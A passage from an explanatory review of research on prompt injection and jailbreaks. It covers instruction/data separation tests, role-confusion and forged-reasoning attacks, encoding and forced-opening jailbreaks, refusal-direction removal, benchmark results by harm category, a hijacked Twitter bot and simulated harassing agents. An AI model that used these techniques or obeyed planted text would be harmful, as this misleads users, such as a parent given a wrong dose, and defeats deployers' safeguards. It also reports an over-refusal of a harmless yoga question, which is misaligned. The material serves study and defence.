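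Willison's best argument for keeping the terms apart is that a defence against one may be useless against the other. A company might buy a "prompt injection" detector that its maker had trained on jailbreaks. The detector could block a user who asks for a napalm recipe framed as a grandmother's story, yet let through an email that asks the user's assistant to forward sales figures to a stranger. The email contains nothing forbidden, and the user could legitimately have made the same request. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues' example of the report and the address supports this argument. Willison also worries that people who dislike safety restrictions on models will dismiss prompt injection as a censorship issue, when it can expose their own email to a thief.

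Willison's account of the stakes is less convincing for the harms in Cisco's table. He wrote in 2024 that the risk from prompt injection is limited if an application has no confidential data and no tools that act on the world. The pharmacy assistant fits that description and could still recommend a dangerous dose for a child. He had taken a chatbot's words more seriously in his 2023 talk, when he warned that a web page could turn Bing's chatbot into "an evil psychotherapist".

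The narrow distinctions are worth keeping when assessing evidence about harm, even for those who prefer OWASP's vocabulary. How often users succeed in getting forbidden content doesn't show how often planted text deceives a user, because the attacker, the victim and the relevant safeguards may all differ. The later sections therefore name the kind of attack each study tested.

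## How does injected text get past a model's safeguards?

A model may ignore a planted instruction because it came from a web page or an email, or refuse it because it asks for something forbidden. These two safeguards fail for different reasons, and many indirect injections only have to get past the first because they don't ask for anything forbidden.

### Instructions and data in one sequence

A model first converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) states formally that the developer's trusted text and an outsider's untrusted text go through the same conversion. A word on a hostile web page therefore gets the same embedding as that word in the system prompt, and the embedding doesn't record where the word came from. The model has to infer the source from the surrounding text,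 including the role markers.

An attacker can't type the special tokens that mark the source of text in modern chat templates. Only the application's software can insert them, as Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) explain in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. If a web page contains the written name of one of these markers, the software splits it into ordinary text tokens. A model could therefore identify the source of any passage by looking back to the last genuine marker, a rule simple enough for a two-layer network to carry out.

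Training doesn't force a model to identify the source of text by the markers around it. In ordinary training conversations, users' messages sound like users and tool results look like tool results, so a model that relies on tone gets nearly the same answers as one that relies on markers. The two rules give different answers only in unusual conversations, which an attacker can create deliberately. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Ariel Fogel, a security researcher who contributes to OWASP, told a conference in June 2026 that there is still no reliable way to enforce the boundaries between system prompts, users' questions and retrieved content.

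### Measuring the separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, proposed a measure of how well a model keeps the two apart. They take a task *s*, a passage of data *d* and a probe *x*, which is a short, unrelated instruction. They run the model *g* once with the probe in the data and once with the probe among the instructions, then compare the outputs:

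sep(g) = E[ D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) ) ]

*D* measures how much two probability distributions differ, and *E* is the average over many combinations of task, data and probe. A model that joined its two inputs and ignored the boundary between them would respond identically in both cases and score zero.

Nobody can list every possible output of a model, so the researchers look for a single telltale word. In one case, the task is to judge the mood of a passage about a disappointing product launch, and the probe asks what a group of crows is called. The word "murder" is very unlikely to appear in an answer about the passage's mood, so if it does appear, the model has answered the probe. To calculate the practical score, the researchers take the cases where the word appears when the probe is among the instructions, and find the share of them where the word does not appear when the probe is in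 the data.

On 9,160 such cases, nine models scored between 13.3% (Phi-3-mini) and 73.2% (Gemma-2B). GPT-4 scored 20.8%, meaning it answered almost four in five of the planted questions it was capable of answering. The older GPT-3.5 scored 56.6%. The researchers suggest that weaker models score higher because they struggle to do two tasks at once, which would not be a reliable safeguard.

Telling GPT-4 explicitly which text to obey raised its score to 95.3%, though GPT-4 had helped write the test. Further training raised the other seven models' average score from 37.5% to 95.5%, but they then answered 50% of the probes they should have answered, down from 67.8%.

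These scores are now out of date, and they were probably somewhat unfair even when they were new, because the researchers put the data in the user's message and developers train models to obey users. A high score can also mislead. *Security--Fidelity Tradeoffs* (2026) points out that a model can avoid obeying a planted sentence either by treating it as text to process or by dropping it. A translation program that silently omitted every sentence containing a request would score well on a test of resistance to planted instructions, even though its translations would be incomplete.

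None of the probes was harmful, so a model trained to refuse harmful requests had no reason to refuse them. Failures can also occur without an attacker. *The Curse of Helpfulness* (2026) observes that they often come from harmless leftovers in documents, such as to-do notes and formatting hints.

### How models infer who is speaking

Low separation could mean that a model mistakes the source of a text, or that it identifies the source correctly and obeys the text anyway. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) found evidence that models mistake the source. They wrapped identical passages from the web in the markers for five roles and recorded the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally for each token. They trained a simple classifier to tell from the activations which marker surrounded a passage. Because the passages were the same for every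 role, the classifier could learn only the effect of the markers.

The researchers next put real users' messages inside the markers for a tool result. Across four open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the classifier still gave the text an average probability of 76% to 88% of being the user's. The style of the text had much the same internal effect as a genuine user marker, and it outweighed the tool-result marker.

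Attacks succeeded more often when this confusion was stronger. In 1,000 attempts at indirect injection, a web page contained a command to upload a secret file, and only the framing of the command varied. The agent's success rate in carrying out the attack was 2% in the group where the command registered least as user text and 70% in the group where it registered most.

Ye and colleagues also imitated the model's own reasoning. Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, then act on its conclusions. The researchers added forged reasoning to 313 harmful requests, which makes this a direct injection used for jailbreaking. Without it, six OpenAI models gave harmful answers to at most 4% of the requests, whether or not the requests used standard jailbreaks. The forged reasoning raised the rate to above 80% for o4-mini and the two gpt-oss models, and to between 17% and 52%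 for the GPT-5 series.

Absurd justifications worked about as well as plausible ones (60% against 63%). Keeping the argument but removing the typical style of the model's reasoning cut the success rate from 61% to 10%, so the argument itself evidently had little effect.

Models also use cues other than style to judge where text came from. Edelman and colleagues gave models conversations with misleading content or counterfeit markers and asked them whether a snippet came from a tool. Misleading content hardly ever fooled Gemini 3.6 Flash, but counterfeit markers did. GPT-5.4 was fooled more often by content. An attack that combines both kinds of cue therefore works on models with different weaknesses.

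Their test of this combined attack used part of AgentDojo, the set of indirect injections against agents. Some of its hostile requests are so blatant that a model may refuse them from anyone, so the researchers also had the user make the same requests directly:

| Model | Followed when the user asked | Followed when planted in a tool result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% |
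| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% |

For four of the six models, it made little difference whether the request came from the user or from planted text. Claude Opus 5 refused most of the requests, but it did so just as often when they came from the user, so its resistance here came from what they asked for rather than who made them. In a second test with harmless tasks, such as forwarding an email, the attack succeeded 72.5% of the time against Gemini 3.1 Pro and more than 95% of the time against every other model. The attacker could insert any characters, whereas a real product might strip some of them out.

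The position of a piece of text also affects whether a model follows it. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Role Separation*, found that models trained to distinguish roles often relied on how close a passage was to the start of the text. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 open-weight models on mostly trivial conflicts, such as how to capitalise the names of data fields. When two conflicting instructions were in the same message, the model followed the earlier one in 72% to 95% of the replies that obeyed either. When they were in separate messages, that share fell to between 23% and 63%.

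Putting a rule in the system prompt gave it surprisingly little protection. In tasks that involved choosing a tool or writing a file, every model followed an operator's policy less often when it came first in the system message than when the same text came first as a labelled user message. The Qwen 3 models tended to follow whichever message came last, while gpt-oss usually followed the developer. At most 2.9% of replies mentioned that the instructions conflicted. In the pharmacy example, the rule about the approved leaflet comes at the start and the fever page arrives much later. The same attack could therefore fail on one model and succeed on another, and the father would get no warning either way.

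### Why training to refuse can fail

When an attacker injects an instruction to do something forbidden, they also have to overcome the model's safety training. Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed two reasons this is possible in *Jailbroken*, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train a model to continue text plausibly, to follow instructions and to avoid harm. An attacker can word a request so that a safe answer does badly on the first two objectives. In one direct attack, the user tells the model to begin its reply with an enthusiastic agreement. That instruction is harmless in itself, so the training to follow instructions favours following it. Once the model has written the agreement, a refusal becomes an unlikely continuation, because few writers agree enthusiastically and then decline.

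GPT-4 answered 22% of 32 harmful requests under this attack, but only 6% when the required opening was a plain greeting. Another attack, which banned the usual wording of refusals, worked on 25%. When the researchers reversed its rules to encourage apologies, it worked on none.

Mismatched generalization means that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training, which covers a much narrower range of text than the model first learned from. GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a way of encoding text as a string of letters and digits, but its makers had probably not trained it to refuse requests written that way. An attack that used Base64 for both question and answer succeeded on 34% of the requests to GPT-4. It nearly always failed on the less capable GPT-3.5, which mostly couldn't understand the encoded text.

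Combining attacks worked even better. One combination got harmful answers to 94% of the requests from GPT-4 and 81% from Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one of 28 attacks worked on each model. Claude v1.3 had refused every role-playing attack, which suggests that its makers had trained it specifically against those, but other attacks still worked. Wei and colleagues could not examine how the companies had trained these models, so their two explanations are inferred from which attacks worked.

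Those models are long obsolete, and the low success rates that Ye and colleagues cite for standard jailbreaks show how much has improved. The underlying weakness seems to remain, however. Forged reasoning got past models that had learned to resist older methods, as mismatched generalization would predict. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tested the idea again by combining techniques that a model could resist individually, and reports that the results support it.

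Neither explanation depends on a particular kind of harm. An attacker can use a forced opening or an encoding with a request for racist abuse or for advice on misusing a medicine. This partly explains why one technique serves so many purposes, although it may not work equally often for each.

### Do many refusals share one mechanism?

A more ambitious explanation is that a model has a single internal mechanism for refusing, so anything that disables it for one harm disables it for the others. The main evidence comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024), a study of 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion parameters.

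A token's activations can be pictured as a point in a space with a great many dimensions. The researchers gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and averaged the activations for each group. Subtracting one average from the other gives a vector, an arrow from the harmless average to the harmful one:

r = mean(harmful) − mean(harmless)

They calculated this at many points in the model and kept the vector that worked best in tests. To remove it, they changed every activation *x* as the model ran:

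x′ = x − (x · r̂) r̂

Here *r̂* is *r* rescaled to length one. The formula subtracts the part of the activation that lies along the refusal direction and leaves the rest unchanged.

The models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests without the change, but with it they refused far fewer and produced unsafe answers. Llama-3 8B, for example, wrote a defamatory article about an American president that it had previously refused to write. Adding the vector had the opposite effect. Gemma 7B then refused to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

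This is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal, but the researchers altered the model's internal calculations, which someone typing into a chat window or planting text on a website can't do. The finding can explain prompt injection only if text alone can suppress the same direction.

Arditi and colleagues added a meaningless-looking string to 128 harmful requests to Qwen 1.8B, a very small model. Activation along the refusal direction, a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing, fell to about the level of harmless requests, while random strings of the same length had little effect. The string also drew the model's attention components, which control how much each earlier token influences the next step, away from the harmful request and towards itself. The researchers stress that they studied only one string and one model.

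Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, tested whether a single direction covers different kinds of refusal in three small open-weight models. They calculated a separate direction for each of 11 sets of requests. These included hate speech, help with crime, unqualified professional advice, and requests that a model might decline for ordinary reasons, such as missing information.

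In Gemma-2-9B, the directions were clearly different, with cosine similarities typically between 0.4 and 0.6 (1 means identical and 0 means unrelated). Yet strengthening any of them made the model refuse more requests of every kind, including harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model refused, such as whether it cited a policy or asked for clarification.

When the researchers removed the direction for safety refusals, refusals also fell sharply on the sets of requests that included hate speech, crime and professional advice. The models still declined about 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, ambiguous or beyond their abilities. So the refusals that matter for misuse seem to share a component in these models, but it doesn't account for every kind of refusal.

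In a replication, *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), removing the refusal direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) compared four models and found that refusal depended specifically on harm in two of them and on moral content more broadly in a third. The result for the fourth was unclear.

*Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in different languages, summarises two further results. Wollschläger and colleagues found families of directions that can control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, so a jailbreak can stop a model from refusing while the model still represents the request as harmful. An attacker therefore doesn't have to disguise a request for hate speech if the surrounding text suppresses the refusal.

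A shared refusal mechanism is a reasonable partial explanation of why one jailbreak can get a model to produce several kinds of forbidden content. The evidence that it explains text-only attacks is much weaker, and nearly all of it comes from small or old open-weight models. Arditi and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for larger commercial models.

### The first few words of a refusal

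Models also tend to begin their refusals the same way for different kinds of harmful requests. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) found that Llama-2-7B-Chat began its replies to 96% of 330 harmful instructions with either "I cannot" or "I apologize". The paper argues that safety training had mostly changed these opening words.

The researchers first tested the base version of the model, which had no safety training. It gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they forced its replies to start with a refusal phrase, that rate fell to 2–16%, depending on the phrase. A refusal is easy to continue once it has begun, so safety training can make a model look safe by changing little more than the opening of its replies.

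To check for this shortcut in training, they compared the safety-trained and base models' probabilities for the next token at each point in harmful answers. The probabilities differed sharply over the first few tokens and much less afterwards. They then started the safety-trained model's reply with the first few tokens of a harmful answer. As they supplied more tokens, the rate of harmful replies rose from near zero to over 50%.

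Models may continue a harmful answer once they have started it because training gives them little practice at stopping halfway. People who write example answers don't normally begin with harmful instructions and then refuse. A model that learns from scores on its own replies also rarely starts a harmful answer once it has learned to open with a refusal. This would explain why the forced agreement that Wei and colleagues tested succeeded. The same attack can work for many kinds of harm, because it only has to prevent an opening "I cannot", whatever comes next.

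In experiments on two families of 7-billion-parameter models, Qi and colleagues showed that training on answers that begin harmfully and then turn into refusals made several attacks less effective. *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Its design has the model write an assessment and a decision before it answers, so that less depends on the opening words. Models that reason before answering may benefit similarly, but attackers can imitate that reasoning too, as the forged reasoning showed.

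### When there is nothing to refuse

An attacker needs none of these ways past a refusal if the planted instruction asks for something that looks harmless. Zverev and colleagues note that safety training aimed at rejecting harmful prompts doesn't address where an instruction comes from. Two of the attacks on the pharmacy assistant illustrate the difference.

The assistant retrieves the hostile review when it fetches customers' opinions of the cough syrup. The model may treat the review as data and merely report that one reviewer wrote something strange. Even if it treats the text as an instruction, it might decline in its opening words, because abusing a customer breaks the chain's rule about politeness and resembles what safety training teaches models to refuse. If it doesn't decline, the filter might catch the insult. A reviewer who wanted serious abuse would probably have to add a jailbreak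 to his instruction.

In the fever medicine example, the father asks an ordinary question, and a good answer would begin with a dose. The planted text is an instruction to give the same kind of answer with a different number. Neither the question nor the requested reply looks like a harmful request, so there is little to move the model's activations towards refusal. The attacker doesn't need to encode anything or force the model to agree. Training a model to abandon a harmful answer halfway wouldn't help much either, since the model would first have to detect that the number was wrong. Both its helpfulness training and its safety training favour a clear, polite reply.

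The remaining safeguards are the chain's rule about the approved leaflet and the model's information about the medicine. That information may not be enough to identify a wrong dose if the dose would suit an older child, particularly if the assistant hasn't been given the daughter's weight. None of the experiments described here involved a planted wrong dose, so this is an inference from how the safeguards work.

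The herbal seller's lie about the rival painkiller has the same advantage. A model can't tell from its training whether the authorities withdrew a product last week, and a true notice of withdrawal would be useful to the customer. Refusing to discuss withdrawals at all would make the assistant less safe.

The assistant also can't simply ignore outside pages. Chang, Nikolić and colleagues point out that untrusted sources may contain information the task requires, so blocking all their influence can spoil the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that even complete separation of instructions from data would probably not be enough, because false data can mislead an agent that follows no outside instructions. With such separation, instructions on the fever page could not make the assistant attribute the wrong dose to the leaflet, but the page could still state that dose as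 fact, and the assistant might repeat it to the father.

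## Does one attack work equally well for every kind of harm?

If many refusals share one mechanism inside a model, an attack that weakens it should make the model more willing to write abuse, false claims and dangerous advice alike. Researchers can test this by applying the same attacks to requests from several harm categories. Nearly all such tests use direct injection, in which a simulated user tries to jailbreak the model.

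### The first shared tests

*HarmBench* (2024) found that the average success rate of attacks was fairly similar across seven broad categories of request, including cybercrime and misinformation, although it differed a good deal between models. The benchmark compared 18 methods on 33 models, and one of the methods was a plain request with no attack. A model trained for the purpose judged most of the answers. It counted an attack as successful if the target clearly tried to do what the request asked, even if it did so badly.

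The researchers left out requests that many people would make for good reasons, such as help writing encryption functions. This makes harmful answers easier to recognise, but it also removes much of the difficulty of the advice category, since most people who ask about drug doses mean no harm.

*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) collects 100 harmful requests in ten categories based on OpenAI's usage policies. It pairs each with a harmless request on the same topic, to detect models that refuse a whole subject. For example, a request for a business plan for a fake charity is paired with a request for a description of businesses that had illegally used donations.

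They also defined success formally. For a harmful goal *G*, the attacker looks for a prompt *P* such that

JUDGE(LLM(P), G) = True

The same attack could look much stronger or weaker depending on which judge scores the answers. Chao and colleagues compared six judges on 300 answers against the majority opinion of three experts. A simple program that searched for certain phrases matched the experts on 56% of the answers, while the best judge, the model Llama-3-70B, matched them on 90.7%. Llama Guard, a filter from Meta, missed 60.9% of the harmful answers.

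### What the attack adds

An attack's success rate also means little without knowing how often the model answers the same requests when nobody attacks it. Suppose a researcher tries one attack on 100 requests for medical advice and 100 requests for abusive messages. If the model answers 65 of the medical requests and 40 of the abusive ones, the gap could exist because the attack works better on medical requests or because the model already answers more of them without it.

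Without the attack, however, the model had already answered 60 of the advice requests and only five of the requests for abuse. The attack added five answers for advice and 35 for abuse. If the model still answered all of the earlier requests under attack, the attack overcame five of 40 refusals for advice (12.5%) and 35 of 95 for abuse (37%). The attack therefore had less effect on the advice requests, even though the model answered more of them under attack.

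This problem is particularly common with advice, because models are supposed to answer many medical, legal and financial questions. A user who types a jailbreak and gets an answer might have got it just by asking.

### Two tests with a baseline

MLCommons, which develops shared AI benchmarks, makes this comparison in its tests. It sends a model each request as written, then versions rewritten with various attacks. It calls the fall in the share of safe answers the "resilience gap".

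Goel, Parrish and colleagues (2025) did this in *AILuminate Security* with 1,200 requests and 39 unnamed open-weight models. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) used 264 requests, eight named open-weight models and 11 attacks in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*. In both tests, AI judges decided which answers were unsafe. Neither test has a category for harassment or misinformation. The nearest categories are hate and defamation (false claims that damage someone's reputation).

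| Category | Unsafe answers in 2025, without and with attack | Unsafe answers in 2026, without and with attack |
|---|---|---|
| Hate | 11.1%, 36.8% | 17.7%, 21.8% |
| Defamation | 18.2%, 41.5% | 11.5%, 19.7% |
| Specialised advice | 15.1%, 35.4% | Not tested |
| Violent crimes | 24.8%, 44.2% | 1.6%, 16.7% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 26.1%, 41.3% | 14.1%, 16.1% |
| Sexual content | 40.7%, 47.1% | 20.3%, 17.7% |
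| All categories | 20.1%, 39.9% | 11.1%, 18.7% |

The 2025 results suggest a weakness shared across kinds of harm. Attacks increased unsafe answers in all 12 categories, and Goel and colleagues concluded that no category or small group of categories was disproportionately responsible. The similarity is clearer when each increase is divided by the share of answers that were safe before the attack. The result is between 23% and 30% for ten of the 12 categories, including hate, defamation and advice, and lower for suicide and sexual content.

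The 2026 results are less even. Hate had the largest increase in 2025, at 25.7 percentage points, but rose only 4.1 points in 2026. Violent crimes had a slightly below-average increase in 2025 but the largest in 2026, at 15.1 points. If some kinds of harm were inherently easier to unlock, the order should have been more stable. Sexual content came last both times, though, and in 2026 the attacks reduced unsafe answers in that category.

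Maple and colleagues suggest that attacks have the most effect where models normally refuse most reliably, because there are more refusals to overcome. Without an attack, rates in their test ranged from 1.6% to 20.3% across the 11 categories, but under attack all of them were between 14.8% and 22.7%. A shared mechanism could produce this convergence, since a model that has stopped refusing might treat all the categories much the same.

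The way they chose the requests weakens that interpretation. They started with a public set of about 12,000 requests, kept those that had drawn unsafe answers from at least two of 12 models, and then favoured those that most models had answered safely. Two reviewers picked 24 for each category. The sample for each category is therefore small and not random. Without an attack, the models gave only three unsafe answers out of 192 to requests about violent crimes. A single request that all eight models answered unsafely would add 4.2 percentage points to a category's baseline, about as much as the attacks added for hate.

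The judge is another possible cause of the convergence. When Maple and colleagues checked it against human labels, it passed 16.4% of unsafe answers as safe and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. With those error rates, it would flag 37.9% of answers even if every answer were safe. It flagged only 18.7% of answers under attack in the benchmark, so those error rates can't apply to the benchmark as a whole. Presumably the labelled sample contained more answers that were hard to judge and fewer plain refusals. But if the judge tended to flag safe answers because jailbreaks made them look strange, that would push the flagged rates for all categories closer together.

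The choice of attack made more difference than the kind of harm. On average, role-play and template attacks produced unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and attacks that wrapped the request in a structured format 32.8%. Encodings, direct commands to override the rules and small changes to the wording each produced them between 12.0% and 14.9% of the time. Under attack, the harm categories differed by at most eight points.

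Averages over several models also hide large differences between them. Unsafe answers rose by about 21 points in the three smaller models, but fell in three of the five larger ones: Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6. The results don't show whether those three models recognised the attacks, failed to understand the rewritten requests, or gave disguised answers that the judge couldn't read.

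### Differences within a single model

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) reports results by category of harm for three of Anthropic's models, using 7,826 harmful requests. An answer counted as harmful if at least four of five AI judges agreed that it was. The table gives the attack success rate, the share of attempts that produced a harmful answer, for an attack in which another AI model tries several versions of a request and develops the most promising.

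| Franco's category | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical and social, including harassment | 8.0% | 8.2% | 13.9% |
| Information and politics, including misinformation | 5.4% | 7.3% | 9.7% |
| Decisions, including medical, legal and financial advice | 5.0% | 5.9% | 10.9% |
| Cybersecurity | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Child safety | 18.6% | 10.2% | 5.5% |

Each model's results are fairly similar across the first three categories. Cybersecurity is very different. Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 were almost equally likely to produce content in the category that includes harassment, but Opus 4.8 was 19 times as likely to help with a cyberattack. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on child safety and worse on the first three categories, but comparisons between the two are less exact because Franco attacked Fable 5.1 with a newer model.

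These differences suggest that a model doesn't have a single refusal mechanism that works or fails for every kind of harm. Anthropic may have strengthened some safeguards separately, for example by training Fable 5 more heavily on hacking requests. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which the research organisation FAR.AI published in August 2026, also reports differences within a model, estimating that an attacker could break Grok 4.5 for under $300 but could break its safeguards in the weakest area for only $24. The test covered chemical, biological and cyber attacks, but not abuse or advice.

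Franco doesn't report how the models answered the same requests without an attack, so some of the successes may be requests they would have answered anyway. The broad categories are also a problem, because the one that includes medical, legal and financial advice also includes market manipulation and psychological manipulation. In Franco's pooled results for the two kinds of attack he used in the same way on all three models, Fable 5.1 gave harmful answers to 45.6% of attempts about psychological manipulation, far above the rate for the category as a whole. The category's overall rate is therefore weak evidence of whether an attack can produce a bad investment tip or a wrong dose.

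The judging rule also affected some categories more than others. An earlier version of the paper used three judges and required two to agree. Under that rule, the same attack on Opus 4.8 succeeded 9.0% of the time for information and politics and 6.0% for decisions. The stricter panel lowered the information and politics rate by 3.6 points but the decisions rate by only one point, which left the two almost equal.

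### Filters and kinds of harm

A filter can stop a request that the main model would have answered, so a product's weak points also depend on what its filter detects. In *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) tested what filters detect with a benchmark called BELLS. They gave six purpose-built filters and six general models 30 plainly worded harmful requests in each of 11 categories, and told the general models to classify each request as harmful or benign. GPT-4 helped label the requests, and two safety experts reviewed the labels.

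These are the shares that half of the systems correctly flagged, with no attack involved:

| System | Harassment and discrimination | Disinformation | Expert advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.7% | 70.0% | 30.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 100% | 70.0% | 20.0% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96.7% | 70.0% | 3.3% |
| NeMo | 100% | 86.7% | 26.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 50.0% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 56.7% | 46.7% | 46.7% |

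Ten of the 12 systems flagged fewer requests for expert advice than for harassment. The other two, LLM Guard and Prompt Guard, flagged none in either category, as expected of products that mainly look for known forms of attack. All 12 systems date from early 2025 or before, so the exact rates are outdated. Each category has only 30 requests, so one request changes a rate by more than three percentage points.

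A plausible reason for the low rates for advice is that, unlike with most abuse, the harm in a question about medicine or money may depend entirely on who asks it or what they do with the answer. A customer who wants to get past a pharmacy assistant's dosage rule might therefore not need to disguise the request from the filter. Newer models wouldn't necessarily change this.

A model may also answer a request that it recognises as harmful. Mariaccia and colleagues found that, without any attack, Mistral Large answered more than half of the requests it had correctly classified as harmful, and Claude 3.7 answered up to 30%. This is another reason to measure a baseline.

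### Different rules for different harms

Even one benchmark with one judge can apply different standards to different categories. Maple and colleagues score each answer from 0 to 2 on how far it treats harmful behaviour as acceptable, and again on how much practical help it gives. For most categories, a 2 on either scale makes the answer unsafe. For violent crime, practical help means usable information about committing the crime, but for hate or defamation the text itself does the harm, so a complete piece that someone could publish can score 2 without containing any instructions. One kind of answer could be much easier for a model to produce than the other.

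People also find the scales hard to apply. On a trial set of 40 answers, nine reviewers had an agreement score of 0.88 on whether an answer was unsafe, but only 0.54 on acceptance and 0.63 on practical help. An answer can also belong to several categories. *AILuminate* (2025), the paper on MLCommons' original safety benchmark, notes that an answer endorsing violence against people of a certain race is both hateful and about violent crime. The benchmark counts such an answer only under the category of the request.

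MLCommons' current standard for the advice category allows a full answer to a medical, legal, financial or electoral question as long as the model adds that it is not a professional and may make mistakes. Maple and colleagues dropped this category from the 2026 test because someone who deliberately jailbreaks a model is already ignoring its disclaimers. *AILuminate* states that the original benchmark doesn't test for inaccurate medical advice.

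If Goel and colleagues' judge applied a similar rule, the rise in unsafe advice from 15.1% to 35.4% may largely reflect missing disclaimers. Under such a rule, a pharmacy assistant that gave a father the wrong dose of fever medicine would pass if it told him to check with a doctor, while one that gave the right dose without a warning would fail. The increase is good evidence that attacks can make models break a rule about advice, but weak evidence that they make the advice more dangerous.

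### One weakness or several?

Jailbreaks can increase both hateful and defamatory output, and they often work across many other categories. The results don't show whether this is because models have one common weakness or several similar ones. The uniform increases in 2025 suggest a common weakness, but the large differences within Anthropic's models suggest that at least some safeguards are specific to one kind of harm.

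Neither equal nor unequal success rates settle whether the mechanism is shared. A shared mechanism could produce unequal rates if a model refused some requests more strongly than others. For example, an attack might weaken refusal by the same amount for an insult and for a hacking request, yet only the insult might get through. Equal rates could come from separate safeguards that happened to be about equally strong. There is even less evidence for indirect injection, since the benchmarks that Iyer and colleagues audited use it only to hijack agents or steal data.

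A more informative test of direct attacks would check whether those that work on a particular model for hate also work on it for defamation or violent crime. If the same attacks succeeded and the same ones failed across categories, a common weakness would be more likely. MLCommons has the records needed for this test, but it has published the 2026 category results only as averages over all eight models. It plans to release category results for individual models once it can give margins of error. Until then, authorised researchers can apply to see the data.

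## How has prompt injection been used to produce abuse and false information?

Jailbreak benchmarks measure whether a model will write something harmful, but in these tests nobody receives the abuse or acts on the false claim. Real incidents have victims, and it matters more what caused the harm. The cause can be an outsider who injected text, the developer, the user, or a mistake by the model.

### The remoteli.io bot

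In September 2022, strangers hijacked a Twitter bot belonging to Remoteli.io, which Ars Technica's *Twitter pranksters derail GPT-3 bot with newly discovered "prompt injection" hack* (2022) describes as a website that lists remote jobs. The bot disclosed its developer's short instructions in a tweet that The Decoder reproduced. The bot was to respond with a positive attitude towards remote work and to write as "we".

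Anyone could attack the bot by posting a tweet that mentioned remote work and included an instruction. According to Vumetric's *GPT-3 'prompt injection' attack causes bad bot manners* (2022), people got it to threaten Twitter users and the president, and to take responsibility for the Challenger space shuttle disaster. The Decoder reports that some of the bot's posts spread false news or broke Twitter's rules.

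One simple method produced threats, falsehoods and nonsense. This is good evidence that a single technique can lead to several kinds of harm, at least on a model as old as GPT-3 with no person checking its replies. It is weaker evidence about harassment, because most of the users seem to have wanted to make fun of the company, and the main damage was to its reputation. Someone who seriously wanted to threaten a stranger on Twitter could have done so without the injection, which only made the threat appear under someone else's name.

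### Harassers who run their own agents

A harasser who wants a model to write abuse has little reason to hijack a company's bot, since he can set up his own. *Echoes of Human Malice in Agents* (Padhi, Lu and colleagues, 2025) simulated this. A chain of three models turned real harassing posts from Instagram and Twitter into keywords, then scenarios, then conversations between a harasser and a victim.

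In the main experiment, one agent played the harasser and another the victim, for up to ten turns. The researchers used two models, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. In the simplest set-up, they gave the harasser only a role and a goal. In others, they added earlier abusive dialogue to its system prompt as a "memory", or had it plan its tactics before each message. They also trained the models further (fine-tuning) on harassing conversations.

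Another model judged each turn, labelling it as a refusal or as one or more of eight kinds of harassment, such as insults, threats and sexual harassment. The attack success rates below appear to be the share of conversations in which the harasser produced at least one harassing turn:

| What the person running the agent added | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| A role and a goal only | 63.8% | 39.4% |
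| Earlier abusive dialogue | 64.2% | 99.6% |
| Step-by-step planning | 57.3% | 81.4% |
| Planning that also considers each message's likely effect | 61.1% | 98.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 96.9% | 99.4% |

Llama harassed the victim in almost two thirds of conversations after nothing more than a request from its operator. Adding abusive dialogue to its memory hardly changed that rate, but doing the same to Gemini raised its rate from 39.4% to nearly 100%. An operator could therefore get abuse from Gemini in nearly every conversation without retraining it.

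The models also differed in how their abuse changed over a conversation, which a test that stopped after one message would have missed. Llama without fine-tuning insulted the victim in about 41% of first turns but about 13% of fifth turns, while the fine-tuned version rose from about 42% to 68%. Gemini with abusive dialogue in its memory became more insulting over time even without fine-tuning.

Insults were the most common kind of abuse, appearing in 85% to 88% of the fine-tuned Llama's conversations. Flaming (heated argument in offensive or vulgar language) appeared in 81% to 85%, and sexual harassment in only about 1%. Padhi and colleagues suggest that developers have concentrated on suppressing sexual and racial abuse and have left ordinary insults relatively unchecked. Racial, cultural and sexist abuse rose from under 10% to between 25% and 41% after fine-tuning, which fits this explanation.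 The rate of sexual harassment fits less well, because the fine-tuned Llama produced very little of it even though it had almost stopped refusing. The scenarios may not have prompted it.

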